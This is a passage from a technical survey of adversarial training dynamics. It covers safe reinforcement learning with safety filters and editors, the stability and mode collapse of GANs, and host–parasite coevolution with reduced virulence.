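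In theory, the Safety Agent should override whenever doing so has the higher value. But Mguni and colleagues report that learning this rule and the values at the same time was unstable, so they trained the intervention policy separately with a standard algorithm. A likely reason for the instability is that each value depends on when future overrides will happen, while the rule depends on which of two values is larger. When the two are close, a small error can flip the rule's decision, which then changes the values. This instability arose between two parts of the Safety Agent that had the same goal, so opposed objectives can't be the only cause of unstable training.

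*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the setup of DESTA's result by fixing the safety side and letting the task policy learn. Its *safety filter* replaces an action only if the action could take the agent outside the largest set of states from which it can always avoid failure. The paper proves that if training starts inside this set, the agent never fails, and any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place. In the long run, the task policy and filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

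This theorem requires a perfect filter, and exact methods for computing one become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. The simulated car that Oh and colleagues used has more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then reach a known safe state, such as a complete stop. It had no violations in two tasks over five seeds, and the task policies earned at least as much reward as those from SAC and CPO. Another version used less computation by relying on a network's estimate of safety. It had violations, though fewer than SAC or CPO.

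### When both sides learn

In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli prove convergence for a task policy and a backup policy that learn at the same time. An action passes the safety check if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state would stay below a threshold if the backup policy took over immediately afterwards. The backup policy learns only to minimise that chance.

The task policy doesn't appear in this test. It affects the data the backup policy sees, but not the backup policy's learning target. Once the set of permitted actions settles, the task policy faces a fixed problem and can settle too. DESTA is closer to the xy game, where each player keeps adjusting to the other, because its Safety Agent plans for a future in which the Task Agent regains control. The best intervention rule may therefore change whenever the Task Agent does.

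The proof applies to problems small enough to represent in a table. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state, and that any excessive risk appears within a fixed number of steps. The designer must divide a total risk allowance among the time steps. Dividing a 5 per cent allowance equally over 100 steps, for example, permits a risk of only 0.05 per cent at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider an equal division too cautious in most cases.

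They also describe how the task policy can get stuck. If the safety side allows an unsafe action that earns a high reward early in training, the task policy may learn to favour that action and keep proposing it long after the safety side starts blocking it. DESTA stores only the action that was carried out, so the task policy gets no evidence against a proposal when it is blocked. RECREG gives blocked proposals a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative, and the task policy learns to stop making them.

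In tests on small environments with ten seeds, RECREG met its safety target in almost every case, and most of the misses were in the larger environments. A neural-network version played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. Over five seeds, it earned more reward than the baselines and kept violations low. But its safety guarantee depends on how accurately it has learned to predict the game.

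Another way to limit the chase is to make one side learn faster. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) update the safety part of their algorithm quickly and the task part slowly. This kind of scheme gives the fast learner time to adapt before the slow one changes much. They prove convergence and test the method on a grid world and a simulated car.

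### Editing an action instead of replacing it

DESTA's penalty for an override ignores how much the override harms the task. SEditor, from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022), penalises that harm directly. It trains a *utility maximiser*, which proposes an action, and a *safety editor*, which adjusts it. The final action is the proposal plus twice the edit, cut off at the limits of the allowed range, so the editor can make a small correction or take over completely. If actions run from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full speed ahead), an edit of −0.25 turns a proposal of 1 into 0.5, and an edit of −1 turns it into full reverse.

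The utility maximiser trains on the task value of the edited action. The editor's objective is:

λ × (safety value of the edited action) − (task value lost through the edit)

The second term is zero if the edit leaves the task value unchanged or improves it. If a proposal has a task value of 10 and the edited version has 7, the editor is penalised by 3. A sharp swerve that doesn't lower the task value adds no penalty. The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier tied to a target violation rate.

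Yu and colleagues tried penalising the size of the change instead. This made little difference in 12 robot navigation tasks but greatly reduced performance in two car-racing tasks. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it affects performance, because a small change to the steering can ruin a lap while a large one may not matter.

The target allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate in the original navigation benchmark. Yu and colleagues scored each method by its task performance relative to SAC without constraints, and reduced the score in proportion if violations exceeded the target. An agent with half of SAC's performance and twice the permitted violations would score 0.25. Over nine seeds per task, SEditor averaged 1.10, while the best baseline, SAC with a multiplier and a policy network twice the usual size, averaged 0.67. SEditor's advantage probably doesn't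 come from size alone, because that baseline had a larger network. On some tasks SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than unconstrained SAC, with a similar success rate.

A score can exceed 1 only if SEditor outperforms the unconstrained agent at the task. This happened in one racing task because the penalty for leaving the track helped the car find its way, while the unconstrained car often got lost.

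SEditor's violation rate still sometimes oscillated around the target. Yu and colleagues point out that every episode had a new layout, and that neural networks can forget old safety lessons while learning new ones. They also warn against using a ready-made utility maximiser without further training, because the editor changes the effects of its proposals and the maximiser needs to adapt.

### Whether these pairs are adversarial

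Yu and colleagues call their two policies "cooperative", which fits the editor's objective, since the editor is penalised when task performance falls. DESTA's agents have separate goals, but neither is rewarded when the other fails, and they conflict only when the action with the higher task reward is also the more dangerous one. Good results from either method are therefore not evidence that direct opposition produces stable behaviour.

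Flet-Berliac and Basu's *SAAC* (2022) trains an adversary that is rewarded for breaking the safety constraint. The main agent pursues the task and gets an extra reward for behaving differently from the adversary. Only the main agent acts in the environment, and the adversary learns from the main agent's experience. Restraint comes from the main agent's incentive to differ from the adversary, not from the adversary itself, whose goal is to cause violations. The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary doesn't gain when the task goes badly. In simulated control tasks, the method had fewer safety failures than SAC and a risk-averse alternative. Yu and colleagues argue that such a design makes the agent too cautious. This could happen if, for example, the agent avoids harmless actions simply because the adversary favours them.

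A third design trains the adversary first, then keeps it fixed while training the safety policy. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani first train an adversary to cause as many violations as possible. They then train a safety policy to behave differently from it and to move towards states where the adversary could do less damage. A separate task policy normally has control, but the safety policy replaces any proposed action that the adversary's value network predicts will lead to too much harm. Rahman and colleagues distinguish this method, AdvEx-RL, from training in a zero-sum game. Because the adversary is fixed, the two policies can't keep adapting to each other during training. However, the safety policy may not learn to avoid violations that the adversary never found, and the safety proof assumes that the adversary has explored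 enough to become optimal.

Rahman and colleagues compared AdvEx-RL with seven baselines in maze and navigation tasks while disturbing the agents' actions. The baselines were safe without disturbances, but most became much less safe as disturbances became more frequent. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75 per cent. The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, so an agent that crashed three-quarters of the way through every episode would score 75 per cent.

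Even after training, two policies that share control can deadlock by repeatedly undoing each other's actions. The safety policy may move a robot away from a hazard and hand back control, and the task policy may then drive it straight back. Rahman and colleagues checked 100,000 test episodes for repeating loops up to 20 steps ahead and found none. They also point out that a deadlock can be useful, since an expensive robot stuck in a safe loop can wait there for a human operator.

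## Generator and discriminator networks

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are the best-known case of two networks with opposed objectives. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed them in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to produce new images that resemble a set of real ones. A *generator* turns random numbers into an image, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.

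In theory, the game has an ideal solution in which the generated images are statistically identical to the real ones. Training often fails to reach it, either because one network beats the other too easily or because the two oscillate around the solution without settling on it.

### The game and its ideal solution

Both networks train on a single number, the value function:

V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

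G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the random input z, and D is the discriminator's probability that an image is real. In this zero-sum game, the discriminator raises V by giving real images probabilities near 1 and generated images probabilities near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and it lowers V by making images to which the discriminator gives higher probabilities.

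The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises V. (Developers may repeat the first two steps several times.)
3. Draw new random inputs and take a gradient step on the generator that lowers V.

The generator never receives a real image. Its gradient passes through the discriminator, which in effect supplies a direction of change for every pixel.

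Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, while the generator makes 90 per cent cats and 10 per cent dogs, all of them flawless. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best discriminator for a given generator is:

D(x) = (frequency of x in the real data) / (frequency of x in the real data + frequency of x in the generated data)

For a cat this gives 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and for a dog 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The figure for cats is low because the generator overproduces them. The formula holds because an image with real frequency a and generated frequency b contributes a log D + b log(1 − D) to V. This contribution is highest when D = a/(a + b).

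With the best discriminator in place, the value function becomes:

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap. In the example, V is about −1.18. If the generator made equal numbers of cats and dogs, D would be 0.5 for every image and V would be −log 4, or about −1.39, the lowest value possible against the best discriminator. So the generator does best by reproducing the real distribution, and the discriminator can then do no better than chance.

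Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches this solution under two idealised conditions: the discriminator reaches its optimum after every generator update, and the updates adjust the generator's distribution directly. V is then a bowl-shaped function of that distribution. Real training adjusts network parameters instead, and Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) show in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that V is then no longer bowl-shaped, even when both networks are linear.

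### How far the labels fit

The generator corresponds only loosely to the expanding side, and the discriminator to the restraining side. The generator's objective improves as its fakes become more convincing, but the discriminator doesn't block any output, and developers usually discard it after training. Developers also want the generator to succeed, since in the ideal solution the discriminator does no better than chance at telling fakes from real data.

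The real data determine where the equilibrium lies, not the opposition between the networks. The discriminator compares the generator's output with a fixed set of examples, so a generator that reaches the equilibrium has copied those examples. This matters for the wider hope that opposed rewards could find a sensible level of some behaviour, since a GAN's equilibrium is the right one only because its developers supplied many examples of the right answer.

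### A discriminator that wins too easily

Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so the discriminator assigns them a low probability, D, of being real. The original loss, log(1 − D), then gives the generator almost nothing to learn from, because its gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, has size D. An image with a probability of 0.01 produces a gradient of size 0.01, so the least realistic images provide the weakest training signal.

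Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise log D instead of lowering log(1 − D). The gradient then has size 1 − D, which is 0.99 for an image with D = 0.01. This *non-saturating loss* has the same ideal solution, but the two networks' objectives are no longer exact opposites.

The problem doesn't go away as the images improve. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why with geometry. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but realistic images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible images. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers also covers only a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a whole patch, just as two wires bent at random in a room almost never run along each other. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and for almost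 every real and generated image, it can give the same score when the image changes slightly.

"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that under the original loss the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where ε measures how far the discriminator is from the perfect one and M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. When ε is 0.01, the gradient is at most about 1 per cent of M.

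To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero, even against the 25-pass generator, whose images were very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100 per cent in fewer than 50 updates. In what they call the best case, the gradient available to the generator shrank by a factor of about 100,000 over 4,000 discriminator updates.

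This experiment also tests the generator against a fresh opponent, and the generator fails. A GAN can still be useful after such a failure because the people who look at its images don't notice the differences that a new discriminator finds. The same failure would matter in a restraining system that had to hold up against new opponents.

The non-saturating loss replaces a vanishing gradient with an erratic one. In the same experiment, the generator's gradient under this loss grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates based on it made the images noticeably worse. Developers using either loss therefore had to limit the discriminator's training, which is hard to do well because too little training makes the generator's gradient inaccurate and too much makes it vanish or become noise.

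### A generator that needs only a few outputs

In the example with cats and dogs, the discriminator gave cats a 0.36 probability of being real and dogs 0.83. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by making only dogs, because every dog scores better than every cat. The correct output would be an even split, but no term in the generator's objective rewards variety.

Once the generator makes only dogs, the best discriminator gives dogs a probability of 0.33 and cats a probability of 1. The generator then does best by making only cats. The two networks are in effect playing matching pennies, and the generator never covers both animals at once. This failure is called *mode collapse*, where a "mode" is a distinct kind of item in the data.

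In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary GAN on a simple dataset of points in eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. They point out that each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, so the generator's output partially collapses towards whatever the discriminator currently rates highest.

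Their remedy, *unrolling*, simulates several future discriminator updates and trains the generator against the resulting discriminator. Moving towards a single cluster then gains the generator less, because the simulated discriminator has already learned to reject that cluster. With ten simulated updates, the generator soon covered all eight clusters.

A harder test used images of three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the ordinary GAN produced about 31 combinations on average, and unrolling ten steps raised this to about 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the figures were 628 and 817. Discriminator size made a larger difference than unrolling did. A weak restraining network lets the generator succeed with very little variety, while the previous failure came from one that was too strong.

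A GAN can collapse without moving from one mode to another. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) suggests that collapse often occurs when training settles at a bad *local equilibrium*, where neither network can gain by a small change although a large one would help. In the paper's experiments with small networks, the discriminator's score rose or fell sharply around some real images during collapse, which pushes the generator towards producing the same output from many different random inputs. Penalising those sharp slopes made training more stable. If this explanation is right, a collapsed GAN can be stable in the sense that its policies have stopped changing.

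The non-saturating loss may contribute too. For smooth distributions and an optimal discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou prove that its gradient corresponds to a measure that heavily penalises implausible images but hardly penalises missing ones. A generator that makes flawless dogs and no cats does well on such a measure. (Attackers trained against language models can collapse in a similar way, onto a few kinds of attack.)

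### One parameter per network

Mescheder and colleagues isolated the third failure, cycling, by reducing each network to a single parameter. Every real "image" is the number 0. The generator always outputs its parameter, θ, so it is perfect when θ = 0. The discriminator gives any number x a fakeness score of ψx, where ψ is its parameter, so numbers above 0 look fake if ψ is positive and numbers below 0 look fake if it is negative.

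In the simplest version of the loss, the discriminator raises the generated number's fakeness score minus the real number's, and the generator lowers it. The real number always scores 0, so the difference is ψθ. This is the xy game with θ in place of x and ψ in place of y, so plain training again circles the solution or spirals away from it.

When the generator's parameter θ reaches 0, the generator reproduces the data perfectly, but the discriminator's slope ψ is then at its peak and immediately pushes θ away from 0. The discriminator's gradient equals θ, so at that moment it does nothing to flatten the slope. The original logarithmic loss multiplies both updates by the same factor, about one half near the solution, which changes the speed but not the shape of the path.

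A *gradient penalty* discourages the discriminator from having steep slopes. The slope of ψx is ψ, so the penalty subtracts γψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective, where γ sets its strength. With a step size of 0.1, the discriminator's update becomes:

new ψ = ψ + 0.1θ − 0.1γψ

With γ = 1, a pair that starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 is less than 0.01 from the solution after 100 steps, whereas plain training leaves it 1.64 away. The penalty acts as friction, as the proportional term did for the Lagrange multiplier. For very small steps, the generator stops overshooting at γ = 2. Raising γ further slows the generator, because a nearly flat discriminator gives it only a small gradient. The remaining error eventually shrinks by about 10 per cent per step at γ = 2, but by only about 1 per cent at γ = 10.

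Unlike the penalty on the size of a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty on the discriminator's slope doesn't move the equilibrium, because the slope should be 0 there anyway. It damps the motion by limiting how hard the discriminator, the restraining side, can push. If the discriminator can keep pushing hard after the generator has reached the right place, the two networks don't settle. Optimistic updates also damp the motion.

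### Replacing the verdict with a distance

The non-saturating loss changes the generator's objective, and gradient penalties change the discriminator's. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) instead changed the quantity the discriminator measures.

*Wasserstein GAN* gives an example in which the real data is spread evenly along a vertical line and the generator produces a parallel line at distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 at every distance except 0, so it does not register a move from 3 units away to 2.9 as an improvement. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. For the parallel lines it equals θ, so it falls steadily as the generator's line approaches the real one.

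A network called a *critic* replaces the discriminator to estimate this distance. It scores each image and is trained to make the average score of real images exceed that of generated ones by as much as possible. Its score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between images, and under that limit the largest possible gap between the averages equals the Wasserstein distance.

This removes the need to limit the restraining network's training. A fully trained critic still gives the generator an accurate gradient, whereas a perfect discriminator gives it none, so Arjovsky and colleagues advise training the critic as fully as possible. They argue that full training also makes mode collapse impossible, since collapse is a response to a fixed critic. In practice they updated the critic five times for each generator update, which falls short of full training.

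They enforced the limit on steepness by *clipping*, which cuts the critic's parameters back to a small range after every update, though they called this a terrible method. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that clipping produces overly simple critics and gradients that explode or vanish. They replaced it with a penalty on any slope that differs from 1, measured at random points between real and generated images.

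Gulrajani and colleagues tested their new method, WGAN-GP, on 200 network designs drawn at random from a set of variations, training each design with both WGAN-GP and the standard loss. By a moderate standard of image quality, 189 designs succeeded with WGAN-GP and 42 with the standard loss, all 42 of which also succeeded with WGAN-GP. They caution that they chose the set to show where their method works, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

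Mescheder and colleagues show, however, that neither the original Wasserstein GAN nor WGAN-GP generally converges on the one-parameter example when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. Under the steepness limit, the best critic has a slope of 1 when the generator is above 0 and −1 when it is below, so the slope must change abruptly as the generator crosses the solution. A critic that learns in small steps changes too slowly to keep up. The penalty in WGAN-GP doesn't help, because it pulls the slope towards 1, while the slope at equilibrium must be 0.

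### What the convergence proofs cover

The proofs for realistic GANs are *local*. They show that a generator and discriminator that start close enough to the solution will reach it, but not that training from random parameters will get them close.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved local convergence for the original GAN under fairly strong conditions. One version assumes that the generator can match the data exactly, and that near the solution it covers the same region of image space as the data. Mescheder and colleagues designed their example to break the second assumption, since a generator at θ = 0.01 doesn't overlap with data at 0. They consider this the realistic case because images lie on thin surfaces in image space. The original objective doesn't flatten the discriminator in directions that lead off the surface, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator away from the data.

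Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proved that a penalty pushing the discriminator's slope towards 0 restores local convergence. The penalty can apply to real images (R1) or to generated ones (R2). The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator at the solution outputs 0 on and around the data, and that it is sensitive enough to detect any small departure from the data. Learning rates must also be small. The table gives their assessment of the main methods.

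| Method | What it changes | Locally convergent if data fill the space smoothly? | Locally convergent if data lie on a thin surface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Nothing | Yes | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN | Measures distance, limits steepness | Not always | Not always |
| WGAN-GP | Pulls the critic's slope towards 1 | Not always | Not always |
| Noise added to all images | Blurs both distributions so that they overlap | Yes | Yes |
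| R1 or R2 penalty | Pulls the discriminator's slope towards 0 | Yes | Yes |

Unequal learning rates change only the pace of training. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave each network its own rate, usually a faster one for the discriminator, much as Lin and colleagues later did with safety and task learning. They proved that the pair then converges to a local equilibrium. With equal rates, existing theory shows only that the pair keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution.

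Their proof requires the ratio of the generator's learning rate to the discriminator's to shrink towards zero. It also requires smooth gradients, which rules out one of the most common types of network. Finally, it requires a best discriminator that changes smoothly as the generator changes. The one-parameter example violates this last condition because, for any θ other than 0, a steeper discriminator always scores better, so no best one exists. Mescheder and colleagues found that unequal learning rates did not make the example converge.

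The local theory is a useful but incomplete guide. WGAN-GP trained many networks that the standard loss could not, although the theory does not guarantee that it converges. In Mescheder and colleagues' tests on large image datasets, however, training soon collapsed without a penalty but remained stable with R1, as their theory would suggest.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the leading GANs relied on many tricks that few people fully understood. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that a better loss makes the tricks unnecessary. Their system, R3GAN, combines both gradient penalties with a *relativistic* loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) proposed in *The relativistic discriminator*.

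An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately. If a single boundary separates the real images from the generated ones, the generator can move all its outputs just past the nearest point on that boundary, which is a form of mode collapse. The relativistic loss instead depends on the difference between a generated image's score and that of a randomly chosen real image. In effect, this keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't satisfy the loss by imitating only a few of them.

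The pairing doesn't stop cycling. Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss can fail to converge without a penalty, and that adding either R1 or R2 gives local convergence. They then tried the combinations on the three-digit images with 1,000 possible kinds:

| Loss | With R1 only | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diverged | 693 kinds |
| Relativistic | Diverged | 1,000 kinds |

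According to the local proof, R1 alone should have been enough, but training diverged early, and changing the penalty's strength a thousandfold didn't help. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training starting far from the solution. Early on, generated images are very different from real ones, so a discriminator can be flat around the real images and extremely steep around the generated ones. R2 penalises the steepness around generated images. R1 alone had worked in earlier face generators, so the failure also depends on the task and the networks.

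The second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss restored variety. A developer who checked only whether training had settled would have accepted the standard loss with both penalties, which missed almost a third of the data.

R3GAN produced better images than StyleGAN2, an influential earlier face generator of similar size. The new loss directly accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. After they removed StyleGAN2's tricks, its distance was 12.46. The new loss reduced it to 11.65, and a modern network design then reduced it to 7.05. They credit the stable loss with making the redesign possible. They did not test R3GAN on high-resolution images of varied subjects or on large-scale generation from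 text.

*Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes GANs as notoriously hard to train, partly because of mode collapse and the lack of a reliable measure of progress. Researchers who use adversarial training as one component of a larger system therefore look at several indirect signs of stability. *AdvSynGNN* (2026), a method for learning from graph data, uses a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty and cites smooth loss curves, bounded gradients and continued variety in the generator's changes to the graph as evidence of stability. These checks can reveal collapse or exploding gradients, but they can't show that the pair is near an equilibrium.

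Adversarial losses have more recently been used in *distillation*, which trains a fast student model to imitate a slow teacher. Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture by passing it through a network tens or hundreds of times. A student limited to one or a few passes tends to produce blurred averages if it trains only to match the teacher's output pixel by pixel. A discriminator that compares the student's output with real images or with the teacher's output penalises the blur. For language models, the discriminator compares the student's answers with a stronger model's. Its gradient can't reach the student through a choice between separate words, so its score is used as a reward to train the student by reinforcement learning.

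Distillation is an easier setting than the original GAN. The student usually starts as a trained model, so its outputs are already close to the target, and developers often add a second loss that ties it to the teacher. The discriminator therefore corrects a generator that is nearly right, which is closer to the situation the local proofs describe.

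## Evolved hosts and parasites

A discriminator that wins too easily leaves its generator with almost no gradient, and a similar failure occurs in systems that don't use gradients. An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. *Competitive coevolution* uses two populations, each scored against the other. The candidate solutions, or *hosts*, earn points for passing tests, and the tests, or *parasites*, earn points when hosts fail them.

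The parasites are loosely the expanding side, because their reward grows with successful attacks, and the hosts are the restraining side. But developers usually want only the hosts, and use the parasites to improve them.

### Hillis's sorting networks

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) made the method well known. Hillis was looking for short *sorting networks*, which are fixed sequences of comparisons. Each comparison looks at two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 numbers, human designers had cut the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

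Hillis first evolved networks without parasites, in populations of 65,536, and scored them on random test lists. The best network needed 65 comparisons. The populations got stuck on fairly good networks that could improve only by first getting worse. The tests also became uninformative, because after a few generations almost every network passed most of them.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the opposing network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, the tests that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. Runs with parasites were consistently faster and better, and the best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. (These are the best results from each method, so they don't show the average gain.)

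In this case the opposition helped by keeping the hosts from settling. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands.

### How winning stops the learning

Suppose each host and parasite is a string of ones and zeros, and the string with more ones wins. The table shows the results when three parasites each play three hosts.

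| | Host A (52 ones) | Host B (55 ones) | Host C (58 ones) | Parasite's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite 1 (54 ones) | Parasite wins | Host wins | Host wins | 1 |
| Parasite 2 (57 ones) | Parasite wins | Parasite wins | Host wins | 2 |
| Parasite 3 (60 ones) | Parasite wins | Parasite wins | Parasite wins | 3 |
| Host's wins | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

At this stage the scores rank the hosts correctly. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, explains how selection can destroy that information:

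1. Parasite 3 has the most wins, so it leaves the most offspring.
2. Parasites 1 and 2 leave few offspring, although they are the only ones whose results differ between hosts.
3. Soon every parasite resembles Parasite 3. All parasites then have three wins and all hosts have none.
4. With equal scores, selection is random, and Host C is no more likely to reproduce than Host A.
5. Harmful mutations build up in both populations, which *drift* until a parasite happens to lose again.

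The winners deteriorate too, because a parasite can lose many of its ones without losing a contest.

### Counting Ones

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduced a game of this kind, now often called Counting Ones, to study how coevolution fails. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) added a built-in advantage for the parasites.

Each population had 25 strings of 100 bits, all starting at zero. Every string played five random opponents, earning a point for a win and half a point for a draw. Each bit in an offspring had a 3 per cent chance of mutating. A mutated bit became a one 50 per cent of the time in hosts and 75 per cent of the time in parasites. Without selection, hosts therefore drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75.

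This drift is fast because mutation resets about 3 per cent of the bits in each generation. A host population with an average of 90 ones would fall to about 70 in 23 generations.

In a typical run, the populations neared the maximum of 100 ones but disengaged twice, from about generation 150 to 175 and from 250 to 500. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' figure from 75 to 90 per cent, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Cartlidge also ran the game 50 times at each of many settings, for 600 generations a run. The average number of disengaged generations rose with the parasites' advantage. Larger populations and more opponents per string made disengagement rarer but didn't eliminate it.

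Cartlidge also tested hosts against random strings that did not evolve. These hosts averaged about 60 ones, compared with about 90 for hosts that stayed engaged with evolving parasites and 50 for disengaged hosts. Hosts therefore learned less from an unbeatable opponent than from a random one, which beat some hosts and lost to others.

### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Natural parasites don't always benefit from doing as much harm as possible. The virus that causes myxomatosis in rabbits became less deadly over time, since a virus that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread. Cartlidge and Bullock borrowed this idea for a method called *reduced virulence*, which changes a parasite's fitness to:

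fitness = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the highest parasite score in that generation, and λ is a number between 0.5 and 1 that the designer chooses. (It is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so fitness rises until x equals λ and then falls. The three parasites in the earlier example would have these values:

| Parasite | x | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
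|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one win) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 2 (two wins) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 3 (three wins) | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the parasites keep their usual ranking. At 0.75, Parasite 2 ranks above the unbeaten Parasite 3, and at 0.5 Parasite 3 has a fitness of zero. The target win rate is λ times that of the best current parasite. If that parasite wins 40 per cent of its contests, the ideal at λ = 0.75 is therefore 30 per cent, not 75 per cent.

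With λ at 0.75 from the start, typical runs stayed engaged throughout, even with the larger parasite advantage. Across the sets of 50 runs, lower λ reduced disengagement, most strongly when the parasites' advantage was large.

The method prevents disengagement but can't reverse it. If every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them, so they have equal fitness whatever λ is. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting populations in a disengaged state, with 30 runs at each of three values of λ. The populations took the same time to re-engage at all three values.

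The first parasite to lose a contest is the first to provide useful information about the hosts, and how many offspring it leaves depends on λ. At λ = 1 it probably leaves none, and the populations separate again. At lower values it leaves many, and the populations are more likely to keep competing.

### Results on sorting networks

Counting Ones has a built-in imbalance, so it can't show whether disengagement matters in practical problems. Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, therefore evolved 45-comparison networks to sort lists of 13 numbers. An earlier version of the reward was used, which rewarded parasites most when hosts succeeded 25 per cent of the time. They averaged 30 runs for each condition and measured the share of all possible inputs that the best network sorted. These milder parasites produced better networks in populations of 25, but the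 gain shrank as populations grew to 100.

Cartlidge's later tests used the formula above, again with 30 runs per condition, in populations of 25 to 225. λ values of 0.75 and 0.5 both outperformed λ = 1, especially in small populations. Full-strength parasites did not significantly outperform random test lists until the population reached 100.

This pattern fits disengagement, because one side is more likely to win every contest when there are few contestants. But when hosts and parasites met only their neighbours on a grid, reduced virulence helped at every population size. Cartlidge suggests that parasites on a grid repeatedly meet the same host lineages and specialise in their weaknesses, but considers the evidence suggestive, not conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyse.

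Hillis succeeded with full-strength parasites, perhaps partly because the populations were so large. The hosts, which were sorting networks, also began with 32 comparisons taken from known designs, and this gave them a head start in what was initially the harder role. A developer might similarly give a head start to a language-model attacker that would otherwise always lose.

### The cost of a weaker opponent

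To measure how much reduced virulence harms performance, Cartlidge removed the risk of disengagement by having a single population play Counting Ones against itself. After 600 generations, the average share of ones over 30 runs was 99.1 per cent at λ = 1, 94.8 per cent at 0.75 and 75.1 per cent at 0.5. With no disengagement to prevent, weakening the opponent only made the result worse.

The loss could matter more in problems where tests expose different flaws. A list that no current network can sort is a fair test, because the finished network must sort every list, and it may also reveal a flaw that all the networks share. Under reduced virulence, however, a parasite made up of such lists has fewer offspring than one that sometimes loses, so these lists may disappear before any network has learned to sort them. A developer could use milder parasites for training, but would still need full-strength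 ones to test the finished networks.

### Adjusting virulence during the run

The best value of λ changes as one side gains or loses an advantage. Cartlidge's first adaptive version estimated engagement from the number of different scores in the population, and raised λ when there were many. In the test where a population played itself, two variants reached 99.2 and 99.0 per cent, so they avoided the drawback of a fixed low value. On sorting networks, however, they did no better than fixed values of 0.75 or 0.5.

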